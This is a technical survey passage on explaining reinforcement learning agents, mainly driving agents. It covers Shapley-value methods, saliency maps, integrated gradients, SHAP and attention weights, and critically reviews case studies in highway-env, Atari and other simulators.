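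Evaluating a one-line program on impossible signs is harmless, but a neural network may do anything in a state it never trained on. Suppose one network trained on this route learns to follow the arrow and another learns to go by the distance. They take the same turns and earn the same return. Marginal removal gives the first network a score of 0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance, and gives the second the reverse. This difference comes entirely from how the networks respond to the two signs that don't exist. Conditional removal gives both networks 0.25 for each feature.

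The same problem arises in highway-env. Drawing each feature independently can produce a row in which no car is present but the distance to it is 8 metres. Beechey and colleagues argue that scores based on such states have no clear meaning. They also argue that unused features are rare, because neural networks tend to use every input to some degree. The second argument is weaker, because conditional removal can give the distance the same score in a network that barely uses it as in one that depends on it.

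The better rule depends on the question. Conditional removal suits an engineer who wants to know which information would be enough to predict the car's turn. An engineer who worries that a road crew might put up the wrong arrow needs marginal removal, because it shows how the network responds to the arrow itself, including on the impossible sign she is worried about. Researchers often make this choice by default, since SHAP, the software most of them use, implements only marginal removal, according to Beechey and colleagues. They point out that earlier studies of reinforcement learning agents with SHAP therefore implicitly assumed that features are independent.

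### Explaining the return instead of the action

SVERL explains an outcome by using the expected return as the payoff instead of an action probability, and it hides features only in the state under study. At the second junction, the arrow was worth 5 to a car that could only follow it. For Agent B, the arrow and the distance are worth 2.5 each, because either is enough to avoid the wrong turn.

Knowing a feature can also lower the return. In a small grid that Beechey and colleagues analyse, each move costs 1 and reaching the goal adds 10. The best move is east from square 1 and north from every other square. An agent in square 2 can expect a return of 7 if it knows its column and row. If it knows neither, it moves north most of the time but occasionally makes a useless move east, and the expected return is 6.83. If it knows only its row, which squares 1 and 2 share, it moves east more often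 and the return drops to 6.5. Knowing only the column rules out square 1 and restores the full 7. The scores are:

φ(row) = ½ [(6.5 − 6.83) + (7 − 7)] ≈ −0.17

φ(column) = ½ [(7 − 6.83) + (7 − 6.5)] ≈ 0.33

A similar effect occurs in a simulated taxi that Beechey and colleagues studied. Before the taxi picks up its passenger, observing the destination reduces its expected return. If it observes the destination but not the passenger's location, it becomes more likely to drive to the destination empty.

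Even an action explanation that covers only the best action can mislead an engineer who cares about the return. In another grid, Beechey and colleagues found a square where the column contributed more than the row to the probability of the best move, although the two contributed equally to the return. Knowing the column also made the worst move more likely, which cancelled out the advantage.

A feature's score for the predicted return can even have the opposite sign from its scores for the agent's action and the return itself. Beechey and colleagues demonstrate this with a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is right. This clue gets a positive score in the explanations of the next guess and of the return, because it narrows down the possible codes. It gets a negative score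 in the explanation of the predicted return, because it leaves two possible codes, whereas a clue of zero would have left only one.

Such numbers are easy to misread. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues corrected their account of the taxi because they had swapped the terms for its two coordinates. They also stress that Shapley values measure contributions to a payoff and do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning. An engineer who concludes from a score that the car brakes because of the gap still needs to test that hypothesis.

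### From one decision to a pattern of behaviour

For action probabilities with conditional removal, averaging a feature's scores over all the states the agent visits does not show how much the feature matters over a whole drive. Beechey and colleagues prove that this average is always zero. On the two-junction route, for example, the arrow's score for turning right is 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. The scores cancel out because each one measures how far a decision departs from the agent's average behaviour.

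Scores for the return don't cancel in this way. Beechey and colleagues (2023) also define a global version in which the agent lacks the hidden features in every state. In a grid with the same policy as the one above, the column contributes 1.43 to the return and the row 0.64. This version comes closer to what would happen to a car with a broken sensor. But the averages that replace the missing features come from states the original agent visited, and an agent that lacks a feature may end up in states the original never reached.

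Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose explaining recurring patterns, such as robotaxis that brake unnecessarily hard near cyclists. They define a behaviour as any function m that assigns a number to a policy, where a higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. Their measure of tailgating uses a fixed collection D of scenes in which the car is close to the one ahead:

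m(π) = average over scenes o in D of [ 1 − π(slow down | o) ]

Replacing the return in SVERL with m would then show how much each feature contributes to tailgating. Because m is an average of action probabilities, the linearity axiom implies that a feature's score for tailgating is the average of its scores for not slowing down in each scene. These scores need not cancel out, since the scenes are only some of what the agent experiences.

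An explanation can only be as good as the measure it relies on. The tailgating formula counts every action except slowing down as tailgating, even moving to a free lane. Rachum and colleagues describe a related problem with overtaking. If the measure uses scenes in which the car ahead is 20 metres away, an agent that pulls out at 10 metres appears to hardly ever overtake.

Rachum and colleagues have proposed this use of SVERL but have not yet implemented it. They have built a faster version of highway-env in which researchers can define such measures and track them during training. As an example, they chose six scenes in which the agent's action led to a crash two steps later, and measured how likely the agent was to repeat those actions. In their training run, the agent first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping right. Later it learned to drive faster and crashed more often,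 because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties.

### The cost of exact scores and how to approximate them

Computing Shapley values exactly requires a payoff for each of the 2ⁿ groups that n features can form. Each payoff involves averages over all the states, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to 2ⁿ times the number of states. The 25 numbers in the highway agent's table form about 33.6 million groups. The largest example that Beechey and colleagues computed exactly was a game of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, which they describe as close to the feasible limit.

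Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace most of this calculation with neural networks. To explain actions, they train one network to predict the agent's action probabilities from states in which a random selection of features is hidden. The network can't predict them perfectly, because different states look the same once some features are hidden. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the action probabilities over those states, which is the payoff under conditional removal.

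A further network takes a state and an action and produces the scores of all features at once. Its training uses the fact that Shapley values are the solution to a least-squares problem. For randomly chosen groups C, it reduces the squared error

[ v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ ]²

where the sum covers the features in C and the choice of groups follows the weights in Shapley's formula. Afterwards, an equal correction to every score makes the total satisfy the efficiency axiom. Explaining returns takes one more network, which estimates the return for any combination of state and hidden features.

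In a Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values were available, every network's mean squared error fell below 0.01. That threshold means a typical error of 0.1, which would be negligible for a return of 8 but serious for an action score of 0.25. Errors also accumulated, since a network trained on another network's estimates was less accurate than one trained on exact values.

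Beechey and Şimşek then moved to versions with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. The amount of training stayed roughly constant, at a little over a million updates for the payoffs and about three quarters of a million for the scores. No exact values are available at this size, so the score network's low training error shows only that it reproduces the payoff network's estimates, which may be wrong.

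Beechey and Şimşek also tried replacing the payoff network with the agent's action probability in a single randomly drawn state that fits the known features. This estimate is noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small Mastermind game, the method halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training on exact payoffs. It requires a way to draw suitable states, which they name as the main difficulty when states are continuous. Cars' positions and speeds are continuous, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work on a highway.

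### Explaining an agent's uncertainty

Two actions can have the same expected return even though one is safe and the other a gamble. Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, extend Shapley explanations to this difference by using the variance of the return as the payoff. For an action a and known features o_C, the variance has two parts:

Var(G | o_C, a) = Var( Q(O, a) | o_C ) + E[ Var(G | O, a) | o_C ]

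Part of the uncertainty comes from the hidden features and disappears when the agent sees everything. The rest is inherent and remains even then, for instance because an opponent plays at random. A feature gets a positive score if revealing it reduces the uncertainty.

On the two-junction route, turning right gives a return of 8 at the first junction and −1 at the second. A driver who sees no sign and turns right therefore faces a variance of 20.25 in the return. Seeing either the arrow or the distance would remove all of this variance, so under conditional removal each gets a score of 10.125. The inherent part is zero because nothing on this route happens by chance, but it would be positive if, for example, roads closed at random.

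Farhadyar and colleagues also change where the payoffs come from. A separate network trained to imitate an agent with hidden inputs may imitate it inaccurately, so they train the agent itself with random features hidden. The agent uses the features it can see to form a probability distribution over the hidden ones, which the researchers call its belief. The same network also chooses the agent's actions. This answers the objection to placeholders, because the agent has learned what a hidden feature means. However, the method can't explain an existing agent that had ordinary training.

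They tested it on noughts and crosses and on a 16-square Minesweeper by comparing its ranking of the features with the exact ranking, using a score where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The agreement was between 0.67 and 0.80 for the expected return and between 0.69 and 0.85 for inherent uncertainty. Both alternatives they tried did worse, though only marginally for the expected return against a random opponent. Against a strong opponent in noughts and crosses, the agreement for uncertainty due to hidden features was only 0.42, compared with 0.23 and 0.18 for the alternatives.

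The explanations leave out uncertainty about whether the agent has learned enough about its current situation, which matters a great deal for a car. Farhadyar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that a correct ranking doesn't show that the estimated variances are accurate.

### How far the impossibility results reach

People often read a Shapley value as an answer to a "what if" question. If the gap has a high score for braking, it seems natural to conclude that a slightly longer gap would have made braking less likely. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods can't support such conclusions in general. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the present input and its average output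 over a reference set:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Linearity here requires that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. This is different from the axiom of the same name.

Such a score reveals little, as an example with one feature shows. Suppose two critics estimate a car's return from the gap ahead. Both estimate 6 at the present gap of 10 metres and 8 on average over all gaps. By completeness, both scores must be 6 − 8 = −2. Yet one critic's estimate may rise steeply between 8 and 12 metres while the other's is flat in that range. The score also depends on the estimates for gaps of 50 or 100 metres, which are irrelevant to whether 2 more metres would help now.

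The theorem makes this general. A user sees only the score and has to decide between two hypotheses about how the output changes near the present input, for example "rising" and "flat". The specificity of the user's test is the lowest probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and the sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

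specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no test based on the score can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its present value and the reference set includes values outside the range in question. The second is that the model comes from a class rich enough to combine any local behaviour with linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second assumption. Most attribution methods give the right answer for purely linear models, which do not satisfy it. The construction also relies on outputs that can take any real value, so it fits a critic's estimate more directly than an action probability, which must lie between 0 and 1.

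Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the scores are more reliable for real models than for the worst models in the class, which the guarantee must also cover. In a family of very simple curves, the score had the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and used SHAP to predict whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. It did little better than guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the input sometimes did better on tables of numbers, but on images every method was close to guessing. None of this involved a reinforcement learning agent, so it is only indirect evidence about driving policies.

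The theorem applies to only some of SVERL's scores. It covers the scores for a critic's prediction under marginal removal, because these are complete and linear. Conditional removal violates linearity when features are correlated. For example, the arrow-following program ignores the distance, so a linear method would have to give the distance a score of zero, but conditional removal gives it 0.25. Scores for the return are not complete in the theorem's sense. At the second junction they add up to 5, but the value of that state exceeds the average value by only 9 − 8.5 = 0.5.

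These scores fall outside the theorem, but that doesn't make them any more useful for answering "what if" questions. Under conditional removal, the arrow-following network and the distance-following network have identical scores, yet only the arrow-follower would turn the other way if someone reversed the arrow. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then running the model many times on suitably changed inputs. For the highway agent, this is much like searching for a counterfactual state. The engineer changes the gap in small steps and has to decide which other features should change with it.

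Every Shapley value depends on the same choice of how to remove a feature. Shapley's proof takes the payoffs v(C) as given, and the four axioms determine only how to divide them. For the arrow-following car, marginal removal gives the arrow a score of 0.5 and the distance a score of 0, while conditional removal gives each 0.25. Both pairs of scores satisfy all four axioms, so two engineers can disagree about whether the distance influenced the turn without either having made a mistake.

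## Measurements on trained agents: saliency maps, SHAP and attention

The method used to remove a feature affects other scores besides Shapley values. Blurring part of an image is a different test from replacing a number with its average, so an engineer using a score needs to know how the researchers removed the feature.

### Blurring or painting over parts of an image

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, wanted to find out which parts of the screen influence agents that play Atari games. Their method blurs a small patch of the current frame and measures how much the agent's output changes. The altered frame is

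I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and falls smoothly towards 0 around it. The multiplication works pixel by pixel, so the centre of the patch comes from the blurred copy and the rest of the frame stays sharp. The score of the patch is

S = ½ ‖ℓ(I) − ℓ(I′)‖²

Here ℓ stands for the logits, the raw numbers (one per action) that the network converts into action probabilities. The formula squares the change in each logit, adds up the squares and halves the total. The researchers repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 patches on an 80-by-80-pixel frame. They then overlay the scores on the frame as a saliency map. A second map uses the critic's estimate of the return instead of the logits.

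Suppose a racing agent has logits of 2, 0 and 1 for left, straight on and right, and blurring the car ahead changes them to 1, 0 and 1. The score is ½ × 1² = 0.5. Squaring removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether the car ahead made a left turn more or less likely. The score can also be above zero when behaviour doesn't change. For example, adding 1 to all three logits gives a score of 1.5 but leaves every action probability the same. Greydanus and colleagues used logits anyway, because their maps were sharper than maps based on probabilities.

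"Absent" here means that the position of things in the patch has become uncertain. Covering the patch with a grey square would remove more information, but the network may react to the square's edges and colour. Blurring mostly avoids this problem, but it barely alters a large area of uniform colour, so such an area can get a low score even if the agent depends on it.

The maps were most useful for agents that played badly. In the racing game Enduro, the agent's output was sensitive to distant mountains but not to the car it needed to avoid. In Ms Pac-Man, several partly trained agents responded to the corridors they had cleared of dots, apparently as a proxy for their own position, but not to the ghosts. This led Greydanus and colleagues to check the reward, and they noticed that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it.

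A low score is harder to interpret. The ball scored very low on the saliency map while the Pong agent positioned its paddle for a winning shot. But the method blurs only the current frame, and the agent has a memory, so it still had information about the ball from earlier frames. The low score shows that the agent didn't need the latest view of the ball, not that it ignored the ball altogether.

Greydanus and colleagues also tested their method on agents for which they knew what the saliency maps should show. They trained some agents to copy an expert player and added a few pixels at the top of the screen that gave away the expert's move. For comparison, other agents saw random values in those pixels. The two groups played indistinguishably, but their saliency maps were clearly different in all three games. The method can therefore detect an influence as strong as a leaked move, but checking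 a researcher's interpretation of an ordinary map calls for experiments that change the game itself.

Many later methods differ mainly in what they replace the hidden region with. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four approaches, including occlusion, which covers each patch completely, and RISE, which uses random masks. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), a second network learns which regions to hide, and the method worked best when the researchers filled those regions with the game's background.

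Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, remove whole objects. Their program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, paints it over with the background colour and calculates

score = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

If turning left has a value of 6 with the car ahead on the screen and 8 with the car painted out, the car's score is −2. Unlike the squared score, this one shows the direction of the effect. But it measures the effect on the expected return, so a car can score −2 for every action without changing which action the agent chooses.

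For the highway-env agent, the equivalent of painting out a car is to fill its row with zeros. This gives one score for the whole car, so an engineer would learn that the car mattered but not whether its position or speed did.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how steeply the output rises or falls when one feature changes very slightly and the others stay the same, so no feature is removed. Iyer and colleagues also drew gradient maps of Ms Pac-Man, and found that they showed only a vague region, whereas the object scores picked out particular objects. SmoothGrad reduces noise in these maps by averaging the gradient over several copies of the image with random noise added. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses SmoothGrad with 20 copies, along with a version of the blurring method that measures changes in an internal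 layer of the network.

Gradients miss a feature's influence where the output is flat. Suppose a car doesn't brake at a gap of 35 metres, brakes harder as the gap shrinks, and reaches its maximum braking of 1 at 15 metres. At a gap of 5 metres, a slightly longer gap would make no difference, so the gradient is zero, even though the short gap is the reason the car is braking.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to its present value x and averages the gradients along the way:

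IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the present input. With a baseline of 35 metres, the braking car's gap changes by −30 metres. The gradient is −0.05 per metre for the first two thirds of this change and zero for the rest, so it averages −1/30 per metre. Multiplying this by −30 metres gives the gap a score of 1, which accounts for all of the braking. In general, the scores of all features add up to the output at the present input minus the output at the baseline.

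"Absent" means "at its baseline value", so the choice of baseline matters. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. Driving has no baseline that is neutral for every action. For example, an empty road gives a car no reason to brake, but it is a reason to speed up.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Suppose a car's target speed is the lower of the speed limit (30 metres per second) and the speed that the gap to the car ahead allows (10 metres per second), and both are zero at the baseline. Integrated gradients attribute all 10 to the gap, because the gap limits the speed along the whole path from the baseline. Shapley values attribute 5 to each feature, because the target stays at zero until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues give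 the same example with smaller numbers and consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

### LIME, Kernel SHAP and DeepSHAP

LIME approximates a complicated model by a simple sum that holds only near one input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write this sum as

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Each zᵢ is 1 if feature i keeps its present value and 0 if LIME has replaced it. LIME creates many versions of the input with different features replaced, runs the model on each one, and finds the φ values that best fit the outputs. It gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. In images, it replaces a region with the average of its neighbours.

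Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights don't produce Shapley values and worked out which weights do. Their Kernel SHAP performs the same kind of regression, but a version that keeps k of the n features gets the weight

weight(k) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. With seven features, a version that keeps only one of them, or all but one, has a weight of 1/7. A version that keeps three or four has a weight of 1/70. The regression therefore relies most on the versions that come closest to showing what one feature does alone or what its removal does alone.

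Lundberg and Lee define an absent feature by conditional removal, which averages the model's output over the values it could take given the remaining features. To make the calculation practical, they assume that the features are independent, which reduces conditional removal to marginal removal. They simplify further by assuming that the model is linear, which lets them replace each absent feature with its average. That average can be an impossible value. For example, if half the cars on a road drive in the left lane and half in the right, their average position is on the line between the lanes.

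DeepSHAP is faster because it uses the structure of the network. It compares the present input with a reference and works backwards through the layers, dividing the change in each step's output by the change in its input. Suppose the first step of the braking network calculates how far the gap falls short of 35 metres, and the second converts this shortfall into braking. When the gap changes by −30 metres, the shortfall rises by 30, so the first ratio is −1. Braking then rises by 1, so the second ratio is 1/30. DeepSHAP multiplies the two ratios together and by the gap's change of −30, which again gives the gap a score of 1. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses DeepSHAP to answer questions about an agent's features, and notes that the calculation is easy for simple parts of a network, such as a linear layer. For a whole network the result is approximate, and Sundararajan and colleagues object that the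 underlying technique can give a feature different scores in two networks that compute exactly the same outputs.

In practice, DeepSHAP averages over a set of background observations instead of using one reference. *Explainable AI-aided Feature Selection and Model Reduction for DRL-based V2X Resource Allocation* (2025) does this for an agent that manages communication between vehicles. The scores then account for the difference between the current output and the average output over the set, so a different set can reverse the sign of a score. For example, a 20-metre gap between vehicles is short compared with the gaps in free-flowing motorway traffic but long compared with those in a traffic jam.

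Saulières found that both Kernel SHAP and DeepSHAP have been used in studies of reinforcement learning agents. Some researchers calculate the scores differently. Sequeira and Gervasio, for example, use XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, so their scores also depend on how well the trees match what they are meant to explain.

### Attention weights

Some networks have an attention layer, which combines information about several objects in varying proportions. In the driving agent of Wan, Li and Kusari (2024), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, the network converts each car's row in the observation table into two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. (This "value" has nothing to do with the expected return.) From the row of the agent's own car, it also calculates a query q. The weight of car i is

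wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the keys and the sum runs over all the cars. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the values, Σ wᵢvᵢ, and later layers turn it into an action. A network can have several sets of keys, queries and values, called heads, each with its own weights.

The network calculates attention weights every time it chooses an action, so a researcher only has to record them. This doesn't involve removing or changing any input, so a weight doesn't measure the effect of a change. The weights are always positive and add up to 1, so a car's weight can fall just because another car has appeared. If two cars have scores of 1 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. When a third car arrives with a score of 1, the first car's weight drops to 0.42, although nothing about that car has changed.

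| Method | What replaces the real input | What happens to a car 5 metres ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring | A blurred copy of the patch | It becomes a smudge in roughly the same place |
| Masking an object | The background | It disappears, leaving empty road |
| Gradient | Nothing | It moves by a tiny distance |
| Integrated gradients | Steps between a baseline and the real input | It changes gradually from the baseline into the real car |
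| LIME, for images | The average of neighbouring regions | Parts of it take on the colour of what is next to them |
| Kernel SHAP | Values from other observations, or their average | Its distance becomes one from another moment, or the average |
| DeepSHAP | A set of background observations | Its distance is compared with those in the set |
| Attention | Nothing | It stays as it is, and the researcher records its weight |

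### A speed controller on one test route

In one of the earlier driving studies, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021) applied SHAP to an agent with only seven features. They trained the agent to control a car's speed in LongiControl, a simulator of a single-lane road with randomly placed speed limits. The agent observes its speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, the next two limits and the distances to them, up to 150 metres ahead. Its action ranges from −1 (maximum braking) to 1 (maximum acceleration). The reward penalises slow driving, speeding, energy use and sudden changes in acceleration.

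The researchers drove the trained agent along a test route, calculated SHAP values at every step and coloured each feature's curve by its score. At 270 metres, shortly after the speed limit had risen to 33.3 metres per second, the agent chose maximum acceleration, an action of 1.0. The current speed limit contributed 1.45 to this value, and everything else together subtracted 0.45. Elsewhere on the route, low speed pushed the action towards acceleration, and an upcoming lower limit pushed it towards braking. These are the effects an engineer would hope to find, and it would have been immediately obvious if the agent had accelerated more because it was already going fast.

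The second upcoming limit had almost no influence, and Liessner and colleagues conclude that it seems less important to the agent. But on this route the limit never changed twice within 150 metres, so the distance to the second limit stayed at 150 metres and the simulator copied the first limit into the second. The researchers built their explainer from the states of this same run, so the distance always equalled its reference value and had to score about zero, however the network would have responded to other distances. A route with two limits close together would show whether the agent uses the feature.

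### Highway manoeuvres compared with an empty road

In the unreviewed preprint *Attributation Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Based Highway Driver*, Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk (2022) looked for patterns across hours of driving in Traffic AI, a simulator that varies the number of lanes, the traffic and the behaviour of other drivers. One agent received 372 inputs and chose among six manoeuvres, such as following the lane, preparing to change lane and changing lane. Another received 162 inputs and controlled the acceleration while the car followed its lane. The inputs described the agent's own car, the surrounding vehicles and the road. The researchers recorded 5 hours of driving for the first agent and 3.5 hours for the second, and calculated integrated gradients for every input.

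Their baseline was a three-lane highway with no other vehicles, on which the agent's car drove at the maximum legal speed without accelerating. The scores of other cars are therefore relative to an empty road. The method also evaluates the network on intermediate inputs, in which every number about another car is part of the way from its baseline value to its real value. These inputs may not describe any traffic the agent has encountered.

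Some of the results matched what the researchers expected of a human driver. The car's distance from the centre of its lane had much higher scores for lane changes than for following the lane, and the positions of other vehicles had higher scores when the second agent braked. The researchers also expected the scores for other cars' positions to depend strongly on the agent's own speed, because a given distance is more dangerous at high speed, but they found only a weak correlation.

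They also report that, as the car drove faster, its speed mattered less to the choice of following the lane, while its speed relative to the limit mattered more. They compare this to a human driver who stops thinking about absolute speed and starts watching the limit. The drop for speed may come from the formula for integrated gradients, which multiplies by the difference from the baseline. The score for speed therefore shrinks towards zero as the car approaches the baseline speed, regardless of how the network works. This doesn't explain why the score for relative speed rose.

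The most solid findings were two programming errors, which an engineer can confirm in the code without any theory about the agent's reasons. Plots of the scores against the features showed that the code had scaled lateral position to run from −2 to 0 instead of from −1 to 1. A block of inputs also had no score in any sample, because a fault in how the network joined its inputs blocked the gradients. According to Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk, this fault kept the agent from using part of its information.

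### Which of the surrounding cars matters

*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Automated Driving Agent in Highway Simulations* (Bellotti, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent in highway-env whose first layer is an attention layer. According to the SHAP values, the agent's actions typically depended most on the distance along the road to the second-closest vehicle, followed by the distance to the third-closest. During overtaking, the agent's own lane position also mattered. By contrast, the attention weights were highest for vehicles near the agent's car.

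Bellotti and colleagues interpret this to mean that the first layer processes the immediate surroundings and the deeper layers base the decision on a wider area. They take it as a sign that the agent anticipates traffic further ahead. That is plausible, but SHAP values also depend on how much a feature varies. If the closest vehicle is usually at about the same distance, that distance gets low scores because it stays near its reference value, even if the agent would react strongly to a change. Moving the closest and second-closest cars separately would distinguish the two explanations.

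Their analysis also showed that the agent could not overtake the last two vehicles at the end of a run. The researchers suggest that it lacked other vehicles ahead to refer to. The scores fit this explanation, because an agent that depends on the second- and third-closest cars could well have trouble once few cars remain.

Wan and colleagues examined attention weights during lane changes, also in highway-env. Their agent observes its own car and up to six others, the ones in front and behind in its own lane and in each neighbouring lane, and controls the throttle and steering directly. They first trained an agent without attention, then had agents with one, two or four attention heads imitate it before training them further. In 100 test runs, the agents with attention generally came within one second of a collision more often than the original. The researchers analysed the version with two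 heads because it was more cautious than the other two and drove the farthest without crashing. The more transparent agents were therefore generally less safe than the original, whose decisions the attention weights do not explain.

The researchers looked at the ten seconds before each lane change. The attention weight on the leading car in the target lane was higher when that car was closer. In one change to the left, this weight rose as the agent prepared and peaked during the manoeuvre, while the weight on the car ahead in the old lane fell. One attention head responded to all the neighbouring cars and the other mainly to the car ahead.

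Wan and colleagues then applied a causal discovery algorithm to the recorded attention weights. This kind of algorithm tests which quantities remain correlated after accounting for the others, and draws a network of possible causes. It linked the agent's car to the cars ahead and behind in the left lane for changes to the left, and mainly to the car ahead in the right lane for changes to the right. The researchers concluded that these cars trigger the lane change, but they only recorded attention weights during normal drives, without moving any of the cars to see whether the agent would still change lane. The algorithm also produced links between other vehicles that the researchers consider spurious.

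### The dispute over attention as explanation

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain anything. They cite a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, *Attention is not Explanation*, and a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to Wan and colleagues, Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair judgement has to consider all parts of the model.

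A driving agent illustrates the sceptics' case. An attention weight determines how much of a car's value list enters the sum, but the later layers may not use that part. If two cars have identical value lists, the network could shift all the weight from one to the other without changing the action. The weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether a car made the agent more or less likely to change lanes.

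An advantage of attention is that the weights are part of the calculation that produces the action, whereas researchers estimate SHAP values afterwards with an artificial input. In Wan and colleagues' network, information about the other cars can reach the action only through the weighted sum. If a car's weight is close to zero in every head, and its value list contains no unusually large numbers, that car hardly affects the present action.

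The two arguments are compatible. Very low weights are good evidence that a car had little influence at that moment, but high weights are only a reason to investigate further. Kim and Canny did this kind of investigation in a 2017 study that Wan and colleagues describe. They masked the highlighted regions of a camera image one at a time and discarded those that made no difference to a steering network's performance.

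### Several methods on one intersection agent

Dahra (2025) combined these methods in a small project, described in the LessWrong forum post *Interpreting autonomous driving agents with attention based architecture*. Dahra trained a deep Q-network on the highway-env intersection task that Veronese and colleagues also used. The agent again controls only its speed, and its attention layer has four heads. Dahra examined the network's weights before and after training, recorded attention during a run, and averaged integrated gradients over 30 runs.

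The attention on other vehicles increased as they came closer to the intersection. According to the integrated gradients, the most important features were whether a vehicle was present, its position and its direction of travel. The first layers also had large weights for position and direction, as well as for the vehicles' speed in one of the two directions. Dahra treats all the results as supporting one another, but a large weight in an early layer doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output, so it's unclear how important speed is.

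The project took up to four weeks, and Dahra acknowledges its limits. He combined the four heads into one for part of the analysis, which could hide differences between them, and he marked several claims as unverified, including that the network calculates distances. He also doesn't state which baseline he used for the integrated gradients. In a ten-run evaluation, two runs ended with a total reward of −1. Only collisions carry a negative reward in this task, so the car must have crashed in both. Explaining those crashes would require scores for the seconds before each one, not an average over 30 runs.

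### Recent work on image-based agents

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) combines SHAP with readable copies of the policy. The researchers trained agents on the Atari games Ms Pac-Man and Road Runner and on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They used three standard algorithms in each environment: deep Q-networks (DQN) and the actor-critic methods PPO and A2C. An image network compresses each Atari screen into 16 numbers. The researchers recorded 1,000 runs per environment, calculated SHAP values for the features in each recorded state, and trained three kinds of simple model to predict the agent's action. The table gives each copy's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

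| Environment and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1471.0 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

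Linear regression did badly because it treats the numbers that label the actions as quantities. In one Ms Pac-Man state it predicted 6.76, which the researchers rounded to action 7, but nothing makes action 7 similar to action 6 or 8. In Lunar Lander, the tree for the DQN agent chose the same action as the agent in 78 percent of states, compared with 73 percent for logistic regression, but it earned far less reward.

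These results provide little evidence about the accuracy of the SHAP values, because Qian and colleagues did not use the values to train the copies. The Atari features are also hard to interpret. A reader can follow a tree that tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and the researchers asked 50 people to apply one, but the test does not show what is happening in the game. The Lunar Lander features are physical quantities such as speed and angle, so rules about them have a clear meaning.

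The A2C agents for the two Atari games are missing from the table because each took the same action throughout its recorded runs, so a copy can match it by always giving that action. In Ms Pac-Man, the SHAP values of all 16 features were negligible. This is correct for the recorded states, because averaging over any selection of them gives the same action, so no feature can change the result. The network might still use the features in states it never reached during those runs.

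### From recorded states to the road

The scores describe how sensitive one policy is in the states the researchers sampled. If a car had driven only on an empty, straight road, most of its features would get equally uninformative scores. An engineer who cares about emergency stops therefore needs a sample that contains them, and recording more hours of ordinary traffic may add very few.

Even a good sample comes from the conditions the agent drove in, so the scores don't show how it would respond to a change such as the lower grip in the Gran Turismo experiment. The sample also includes only the relations between features that held in those conditions. If faster cars always keep to the left in the simulator, an agent may use lane position as a proxy for speed, and its scores can look sensible until it drives in a country where the fast lane is on the right.

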